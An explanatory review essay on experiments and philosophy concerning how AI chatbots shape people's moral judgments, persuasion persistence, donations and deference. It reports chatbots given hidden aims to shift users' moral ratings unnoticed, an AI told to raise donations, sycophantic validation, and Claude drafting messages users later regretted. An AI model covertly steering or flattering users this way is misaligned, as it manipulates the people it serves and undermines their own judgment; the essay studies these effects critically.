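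To account for regression to the mean, the researchers also split the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, so that they could compare high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change moved significantly further than the matching neutral ratings, in both directions. The neutral ratings hardly moved. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the evidence is weak for the lenient direction (p = .045).

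This is less reassuring about the effect two weeks later, because ratings have much more room to regress over two weeks than over five minutes, when people still remember their first rating. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but they compared the rating after the chat with the rating two weeks later. To measure a lasting effect, they needed to compare the two conditions on the change from the first rating to the last. Between the chat and the final rating, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same.

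The same pattern could appear even if the chatbot's effect had not lasted at all. Suppose two sets of ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot persuades people to lower the first set to 7, where it stays. The second set is still at 7.5 after the neutral chat but drifts down to 7 over the next two weeks. The persuaded ratings have held steady and the neutral ratings have fallen, so the two sets no longer differ.

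The gap after two weeks may be larger than zero, but the paper does not report the average neutral ratings that would show its size. Its results imply that the gap shrank, since the neutral ratings were catching up. For low ratings, the comparison involved only about 20 people and found no significant difference over the two weeks. The control analyses therefore support an immediate effect but don't establish a lasting one.

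Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's hidden aim. Discussing an event for five minutes could moderate people's judgments by raising points they had missed, which a chat about pets would not do. Conlon and Schwardmann found that conversations with an ordinary AI brought opposing decisions closer together, although nobody had told the AI to moderate them. Having the chatbot push some ratings toward the ends of the scale would have helped distinguish persuasion from the moderating effect of discussion.

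Choosing the direction at random would have been the simplest solution. The chatbot did this whenever a first rating was exactly 5, but the researchers do not report those conversations separately.

### The weaker effect on punishment

If the conversations had changed people's moral values, one might expect their views about punishment to change too. On the overall measure, punishment ratings moved slightly more in the intended direction after the persuasive chats than after the neutral ones, but this difference had disappeared two weeks later.

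After stricter arguments, average punishment ratings rose from 3.2 to 3.9 and then to 4.3, and only the last figure was significantly higher than the first. After lenient arguments, they fell from 6.5 to 6.4 and then to 6.2, a drop that could easily be chance.

The researchers note that they instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment, and that people may treat the two as separate questions. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The chatbot chose which way to push based on the immorality rating, so it picked out events that the person had rated unusually high or low on immorality. The punishment ratings for the same events would usually have been less extreme for that person, so they would be expected to drift back less.

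Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but someone could notice it and still like the chatbot. Asking participants at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been more informative.

### Eighteen weeks of opinions about kidneys

Sheen's experiments at the University of Waterloo are less vulnerable to regression because the chatbot argued for the same conclusion with everyone and a randomly assigned control group had no chatbot. In the first, the kidney-market experiment described earlier, GPT-3.5 used one of four kinds of argument in a live exchange of three short replies. The narrative argument was about Leila, a woman in a mountain village who needed a transplant and could not legally pay for one.

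People who talked to the chatbot moved toward favouring legal markets by a little over half a point on a nine-point scale. The control group, who wrote a paragraph about their own view, did not move. This comparison controls for the effect of thinking about the topic, which the chats about pets in Hong Kong could not do.

Sheen contacted participants again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The difference between the chatbot and control groups was 0.42 standard deviations immediately and 0.26 after a week. At seven and eighteen weeks it was below 0.2 and no longer statistically significant. By then the sample had also shrunk, from 632 people to 449 and then to 350.

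Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted eighteen weeks, because the people who had talked to the chatbot were still significantly more favourable than at the start (4.27 against 3.95) and the control group was not. That reasoning is unreliable because the remaining chatbot group had 267 people and the control group only 85, so the same small change could be significant in one and not in the other. Comparing the groups directly gives a difference of 0.36 points, with an approximate 95% interval from -0.1 to 0.85, so the effect could have disappeared or lasted in full.

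The thesis also reports that only the narrative arguments still worked after seven weeks, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that their effects last longer than those of the other arguments. A test of whether the groups had changed by different amounts found no sign that they had (p = .77). The narrative group was 0.22 standard deviations from its starting point, compared with 0.19 for utilitarian arguments, 0.18 for emotional ones and 0.14 for deontological ones. The narrative result fell just inside the threshold for significance and the others just outside it.

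The second experiment had 867 American participants. About two thirds discussed either kidney markets or free trade with GPT-4o, and the rest wrote a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot explained why the participant's own party supported the policy or why the opposing party was against it. Opinions on free trade shifted about as much as opinions on kidney markets, although Sheen had expected them to be harder to shift because people would have thought about free trade more.

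The chatbot's effect was again clear immediately (0.36 standard deviations) but uncertain after a week (0.13, p = .10), when 678 people answered. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed slightly more over the week, but those who remembered its arguments more accurately had not. Vividness accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much people changed, so it would be a poor guide to whose change will last.

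### Most of the effect fades within months

A much larger follow-up shows more clearly how persuasion fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had skilled human persuaders and AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, argue for UK policy positions in live text conversations. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied.

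Among the conversations with follow-up data, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points by September (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI thus kept about 14% of its effect, and the remaining effect is hard to explain as participants briefly trying to please the researchers.

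If the effect in Sheen's first experiment faded to the same extent, it would have shrunk to less than a tenth of a point, far too small to detect with 350 people. By comparison, the growing effect reported from Hong Kong looks unusual, which is another reason to suspect that regression contributed to it.

These follow-ups concern policies, and no experiment has followed a personal moral decision for as long. For a one-off decision, the influence may not need to last. If ChatGPT persuades someone to sell the laptop online this afternoon, regretting it next week will not get it back. The outcome then depends on whether people act on the advice while they still agree with it.

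### Advice about real money

Maier and colleagues tested this with the £97 donation decision described earlier. Some people consulted GPT-5.5, some consulted another participant and some decided without advice. The lottery was real, and the researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of advisor they had.

People gave about £5 less on average after talking to the AI than without advice, with an approximate 95% interval from £10 less to £1 more. The AI may have made people noticeably less generous, so the experiment doesn't show that it had no effect. The result is evidence against a sizeable increase in giving, however. The Bayes factor of 2.4 is only weak evidence for no difference.

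People who had talked to the AI were slightly more likely than those with human advisors to say that the advice had changed their minds, but there was little sign of this in their donations. In both groups, the amount people named before the conversation very strongly predicted what they finally gave.

One reason is that the AI rarely contradicted anyone. According to an automated analysis of the conversations, it never challenged the person's plan, while human advisors did so in 3% of theirs. The experiment therefore mostly tested validating advice, which seldom changes people's choices in other experiments either.

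### An AI told to raise money

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a live text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser, or with an AI that talked about an unrelated topic. The 18 fundraisers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They earned £140 an hour, and the most successful received up to £1,000 more.

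The researchers instructed Claude to increase donations by giving concrete facts about what each one would achieve. People who talked to it gave 21 pence more on average than those who had the unrelated conversation, while the fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

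Claude persuaded more people to give than the fundraisers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

### Do the two donation experiments conflict?

The table expresses both results as percentages of the money people could give. The intervals for the first experiment are approximate.

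| | Maier and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI had to do | Give advice, with no side to argue | Increase donations |
| Comparison group | No conversation | Conversation about something else |
| Money at stake | £97, if the person won the lottery | £1 bonus |
| Did people know it was an AI? | Yes | The researchers did not say |
| Effect of the AI | -5 points (-11 to 1) | +21 points (17 to 26) |
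| Effect of the human | -2 points (-8 to 4) | +7 points (2 to 12) |

Chance cannot account for the difference, because the two intervals for the AI are far apart. But the results are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI can change donations when told to, while Maier and colleagues tested what happens when people ask for advice from an AI that has no such goal.

The difference in comparison groups probably matters less. A comparison group that has an unrelated conversation controls for the time and attention any chat takes up, unlike one that has no conversation. In the £97 experiment, only the people with an advisor named an amount beforehand. These details are unlikely to have produced a gap of 26 percentage points. People in the £97 experiment also had room to give more, since those without advice kept more than two thirds of the prize.

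The instruction is the most likely explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. The stakes also differed. Giving away 21 pence is a small sacrifice, and someone deciding about £97 might resist the same facts. A direct test would keep the model and prize the same, and tell the AI to raise donations in half of the conversations and only to advise in the rest.

Maier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the advice also favoured a particular choice. Leib and colleagues found that advice promoting dishonesty made people behave more dishonestly when money was at stake, whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

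Predicting such behaviour from people's opinions would be risky. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that an AI's effects on attitudes and actions could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to move people to political action. The same caution applies to the Hong Kong ratings of immorality and to the willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues measured. No experiment has yet tested whether people who talk to an approving chatbot later apologise less to the person they quarrelled with.

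### Looking for moral influence in real conversations

Outside experiments, people choose what to ask and live with the results of their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Its lead author worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The researchers wanted to know how often Claude might lead people to moral judgments that do not reflect their own values, which they call value judgment distortion.

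A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers looked for conversations in which such a distortion could easily occur. They rated each one on how far the user handed moral judgment over to the AI:

| Level | What happens in the conversation | How common |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users to work out their own values | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
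| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

A small Claude model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Opus 4.5 then summarised groups of similar conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers studied patterns in these summaries instead of reading what individuals had written.

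The rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. Moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, so wrongly rating even one in ten moderate cases as severe would roughly double the number of severe cases. The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to find.

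A rate of 1 in 2,100 is low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use as an illustration, it would mean about 48,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The moderate and severe cases often resemble the quarrels in earlier experiments, except that the AI judged someone who was not in the conversation. It called partners "toxic" or "manipulative", assigned blame for disputes in percentages, and told users to leave or block someone. Users had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom objected to the answer.

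### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative. Claude says yes and advises her to leave, and she replies that it is right and that she will. The transcript would look the same whether the advice changed her mind or validated a decision she had made weeks earlier and wanted someone to agree with.

The transcripts don't include a record of her view before she consulted the AI, as a before-and-after experiment would, or a comparison group to show what similar people decide without it. People who ask a chatbot such a question are also likely to be in worse relationships than people who don't, so a high rate of break-ups among them would not show that the chatbot was responsible.

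The rating measures how much a person relies on the AI for moral judgments, whether or not they change their mind. The researchers stress that relying on someone else's judgment is not always harmful. Someone who asks for dozens of verdicts might receive only ones that fit their values, while someone who asks a single question might be badly misled.

The researchers also searched the 1.5 million conversations for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found none for value judgments. This is weak evidence that no such distortion happened, because a user would have had to recognise the problem and say so in the same conversation. Someone who came to regret a break-up six months later would be unlikely to reopen the old chat to mention it.

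Users' ratings are also inconclusive. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that users' values or actions had actually been distorted, but regret was one of those signs, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

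The evidence is more direct when users report what they did. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, and some said things like "it wasn't me". Claude plainly influenced what they sent, but the transcripts cannot show whether they would otherwise have sent something kinder, something worse or nothing.

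## When is a change of mind prompted by an AI an improvement?

Even if a transcript could show what people would have sent without Claude, someone would still have to judge which message was better. Most experiments on moral advice have the same problem, because dilemmas such as the promise to the uncle have no established right answer.

AI researchers face a similar problem when they test the models themselves. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or crowdworkers. Where reasonable people can disagree, matching such a standard does not make an answer correct. Only 10 papers assessed whether the answers were reasonable.

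Some experiments suggest that an AI can lead people to the wrong moral judgment, even when we don't know which judgment is right. In the follow-up footbridge experiment, most people approved of pushing the man after reading ChatGPT's argument for it, and most disapproved after reading its argument against it. If the question has a single right answer, one group was wrong far more often than the other, solely because of the argument it was randomly assigned.

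### The dispute over moral deference

Philosophers have long debated whether something is wrong with adopting a moral view, even a correct one, only because a reliable advisor holds it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) reviews the debate. It is fine to trust a friend who says that animals can suffer, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Hills calls a moral claim without supporting reasons "pure moral testimony". The bare recommendation to sell the laptop online comes close to this.

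Hills's own explanation is that pure testimony can provide moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which consists of several abilities. Someone who understands why they should keep the promise can follow an explanation of why, give one in their own words, and work out the conclusion from the reasons or the reasons from the conclusion. They can also do this for similar cases, such as a promise to sell a neighbour a bicycle. People acquire these abilities mostly through practice.

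Understanding also affects whether an action deserves moral credit. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was the right thing to do acts rightly, but not for the reasons that make the action right.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Howell's main worry is about character. A generous person believes in giving, wants to give and feels good about it, and these attitudes support one another. Someone who learns from the app that giving is right may know it and still not want to give.

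Howell doubts that understanding is the main thing missing when people defer. He gives the example of Ursula, who explains her moral reasons badly but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. She seems admirable in a way that a user of the app might not be. Hills replies that people can hold moral beliefs unconnected to their feelings even without deferring. Someone can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Trusting a good advisor could also be a first step, and the feelings could develop later.

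Neither critic thinks deferring is always wrong. Howell accepts that people should often defer if they would otherwise risk doing wrong, although it would be better to reach the answer themselves. Hills discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should believe women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why.

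Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required. Jones and Schroeter (2014) challenge the claim about moral credit by arguing that people can learn moral reasons from someone else and then act for those reasons. Their argument would help defend following a chatbot that explains its advice, but not one that gives only a verdict.

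Enoch's argument depends on how reliable the advisor is. Suppose a person gets 70% of two-option moral questions right, an AI gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right 63% of the time, so the person should switch. If the AI gets only 60% right, it will be right in just 39% of disagreements, so the person should keep their own answer. Without agreed answers to moral questions, it is hard to know whether a real chatbot is more reliable than the person it advises.

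### Applying a user's values or questioning them

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes and criticises a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu for an AI advisor that applies the user's own moral standards. The user would enter their moral principles, and the system would gather the relevant facts and work out what those principles recommend, without emotion or favouritism. Experts would add some basic limits, such as never advising anyone to steal.

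Deferring to an AI advisor that applies a person's own values might be less troubling than deferring to one with its own values. Howell makes a similar distinction about priests. A person might ask a priest how values they both hold apply to a difficult case, or ask what to value in the first place. Howell finds the second kind of deference more problematic.

Lara and Deckers object that an advisor of the first kind leaves users little to do except accept or reject its answer. They propose a Socratic assistant that would question users and discuss their reasons with them, so that they get better at making moral decisions themselves.

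Liu and colleagues doubt that people have a stable set of principles to enter. The values people prioritise change with their experiences and with how someone describes a situation, and Liu and colleagues regard some of this flexibility as useful. A person who entered "keep promises" in January might think differently about that principle in June, after a relative exploited a promise.

They also argue that users would judge the advice with the same biases that the advisor was supposed to correct. People would accept advice that suited them and reject the rest, so the advisor would only reinforce the views they already held. If the system learned from these reactions, it might stop giving unwelcome advice.

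The experiments only partly support this. Most people keep a decision that an AI contradicts, but some change it. The second worry looks more serious because chatbots already side with users too readily.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) favour the Socratic design in *Rage against the authority machines*. They want an advisor to draw attention to things that users then judge for themselves, like a friend who points at the window instead of saying it is raining. People who only follow an advisor's verdicts will be no better at moral decisions when it is unavailable, and may get worse through lack of practice.

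### Three tests that need no answer key

Researchers can examine how someone changed their mind without deciding which answer is right. One test is whether the person responds to the quality of the reasons. People who disagree about the promise to the uncle can still agree that a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels is a bad reason to break it.

Landes and colleagues applied this test in their laptop study. The follow-up footbridge experiment applied part of it by comparing advice with and without an argument. People seem able to reject nonsense, but there is much weaker evidence that good reasons persuade them more than no reasons.

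Hills's list of abilities suggests a stricter version, in which people must apply their new view to a similar case without help. Suppose someone decides to sell the laptop online because the uncle will understand. They should hesitate in a second case where the uncle has already turned down another laptop while waiting for this one. A person who had simply deferred to the AI would have no reason of their own to treat the two cases differently.

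A second test is whether people keep their new view after hearing the other side. Most of the cadets' first changes did not last. But abandoning a new view isn't necessarily a failure, because the second argument may be better. A clearer warning sign is a final view that depends on the order of the arguments, since the order has no bearing on who is right.

In their second experiment, Aydin and Malle randomly varied the order in which people heard the two sides. People's final support still leaned toward the side they heard last, though less than it did after they heard only one argument, so hearing both sides reduced the influence of chance but didn't remove it.

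The third test is whether the person endorses the change later. On Howell's definition, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains their belief as well as what first prompted it. Someone who switches because ChatGPT recommended it is therefore no longer deferring if they later come to see the reasons for themselves. A second answer given within minutes of the advice can't show whether this will happen.

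The follow-ups in Hong Kong, at Waterloo and by Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether changes lasted, not whether people endorsed them. A person may repeat a view only because they remember giving it. Howell considers someone who has forgotten their moral values and learns that they used to think abortion was wrong. Readopting the view for that reason would still be deference, though to their own past self. A change can also fade because someone forgot the argument for it, without deciding that the argument was bad.

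Researchers could test endorsement directly by showing people their first and second answers, explaining how the AI came to give its advice, and asking which answer they stand by and why. The closest evidence comes from the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Endorsement can also mislead, because if an AI has changed what someone values, they will judge the change by their new values.

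A person could pass all three tests and still be wrong, but someone who fails them probably didn't change their mind for good reasons, even if their new answer is right.

### How stable is the advice?

Deferring to an AI makes little sense if its verdict depends on how the user phrases the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts change with phrasing, using 2,939 quarrels posted between January and March 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since replaced by newer ones.

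The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or give no verdict. Another model rewrote the posts in various ways without changing the underlying conflict. The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A minor edit, such as an irrelevant detail about the weather | 7.5% |
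| A remark that might sway the model, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate message that developers use to direct the model | 22.5% |
| The model received only the post, with no instructions | 55.0% |

Minor edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did. Retelling the story changed far more of them, 27.3% when it was told in the third person. Retelling it in the first person without the forum's own vocabulary still changed 21.3%, so the effect is not due only to point of view.

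The last three figures aren't directly comparable with the rest, because the researchers chose posts for the format tests so that each of four verdicts was equally common. Verdicts that blamed only the other person were the most stable. They made up over half of the full collection but only about a quarter of this sample, so the format tests included a larger share of cases in which verdicts change easily.

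The 55% also includes some error in classifying the replies. Without instructions, the models wrote ordinary advice, so another model had to classify each reply by whom it blamed. Two people who classified some of these replies agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but agreed on whether the narrator was at fault 89% of the time.

Still, a post without instructions is closest to what an ordinary user would type. In this format, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when the researchers asked for a verdict first. They gave no clear verdict in another 21%. A model that can find fault with the narrator when asked to judge may therefore offer mostly support when someone just describes a quarrel.

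Users can't easily predict how their wording will affect a model's verdict. One narrator questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. Across all the posts, such self-justification slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator.

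### Why instability matters more to people who defer

If each quarrel has one right verdict and retelling it leaves out nothing morally important, a model that gives different verdicts on two versions of the same quarrel must be wrong on at least one. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, so the models were wrong at least 12% of the time on average across the original and retold versions. The error rate could be higher, because a model can also give the same wrong verdict on both versions.

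People who defer to the AI adopt these errors. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister might get one verdict if they describe the quarrel as their own and another if they describe the same events as a friend's problem. If they accept whichever verdict they get, their view of the quarrel will depend on how they worded the question.

People who judge the reasons for themselves have some protection against unreliable advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of a biologist whose colleague jokes that she has botched her statistics. The joke prompts her to think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. The remark wasn't sincere, but she can learn from it because she can check it herself. In the same way, an unreliable chatbot can still point out that the sister had been ill that week.

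Weighing a chatbot's reasons offers limited protection, because a chatbot that changes its verdict usually changes its argument as well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest treating a model's explanation as a rationalisation of whatever verdict it has reached. A person who sees only the reasons for one side may be misled even if they weigh each one carefully.

Users can roughly check how stable a verdict is by asking the model again. Rewriting a post changed the verdict most often when the model's verdicts already varied across repeated judgments of that post. However, a consistent verdict may only reflect a consistent bias. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the sample used for the format tests, so choosing such a model doesn't ensure a stable verdict.

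### Which remedies have researchers tested?

One remedy is for the AI to present more than one side. Aydin and Malle gave people opposing arguments in turn, Wolff showed them conflicting recommendations together, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested a chatbot that presented several perspectives.

These experiments measured people's final decisions or how confident they felt, not whether they understood the problem better. Two-sided advice can also mislead people when one side is plainly weaker. If someone asks whether a remark was sexist, for example, a balanced list of considerations could make a clear case look doubtful.

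Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that an AI advisor that asks questions before giving a verdict would make users do more of the thinking, but they support this with philosophical arguments, not a trial. The closest experimental evidence is that a challenging version of GPT-4o left people less certain than a sycophantic version did, but the challenging version questioned people's views instead of helping them develop their own. Also, becoming less certain is an improvement only for people who were too certain to begin with.

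Questions can steer people too, and the Hong Kong chatbot could use them to pursue its hidden aim. A Socratic assistant would therefore need to ask questions that could lead to either answer.

Chatbots could also refuse to give moral advice. By the time of the follow-up footbridge experiment in May 2023, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* points out that many everyday decisions involve a moral dilemma that a chatbot might not recognise. A chatbot that refused to help with any such decision would be of little use.

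In the same paper, the researchers recommend teaching people how chatbots work and improving their "ethical literacy", but they tested neither. Knowing that advice came from ChatGPT wasn't enough to stop it influencing the participants. The researchers think people with firm moral convictions would be harder to sway.

But people with firm convictions would resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Teaching the abilities on Hills's list might serve people better, because someone who can explain a moral reason and apply it to a new case is better able to tell whether an AI's argument is good. They might then change their minds less often after weak arguments and more often after strong ones, so a lower switch rate would not show that the teaching had worked.
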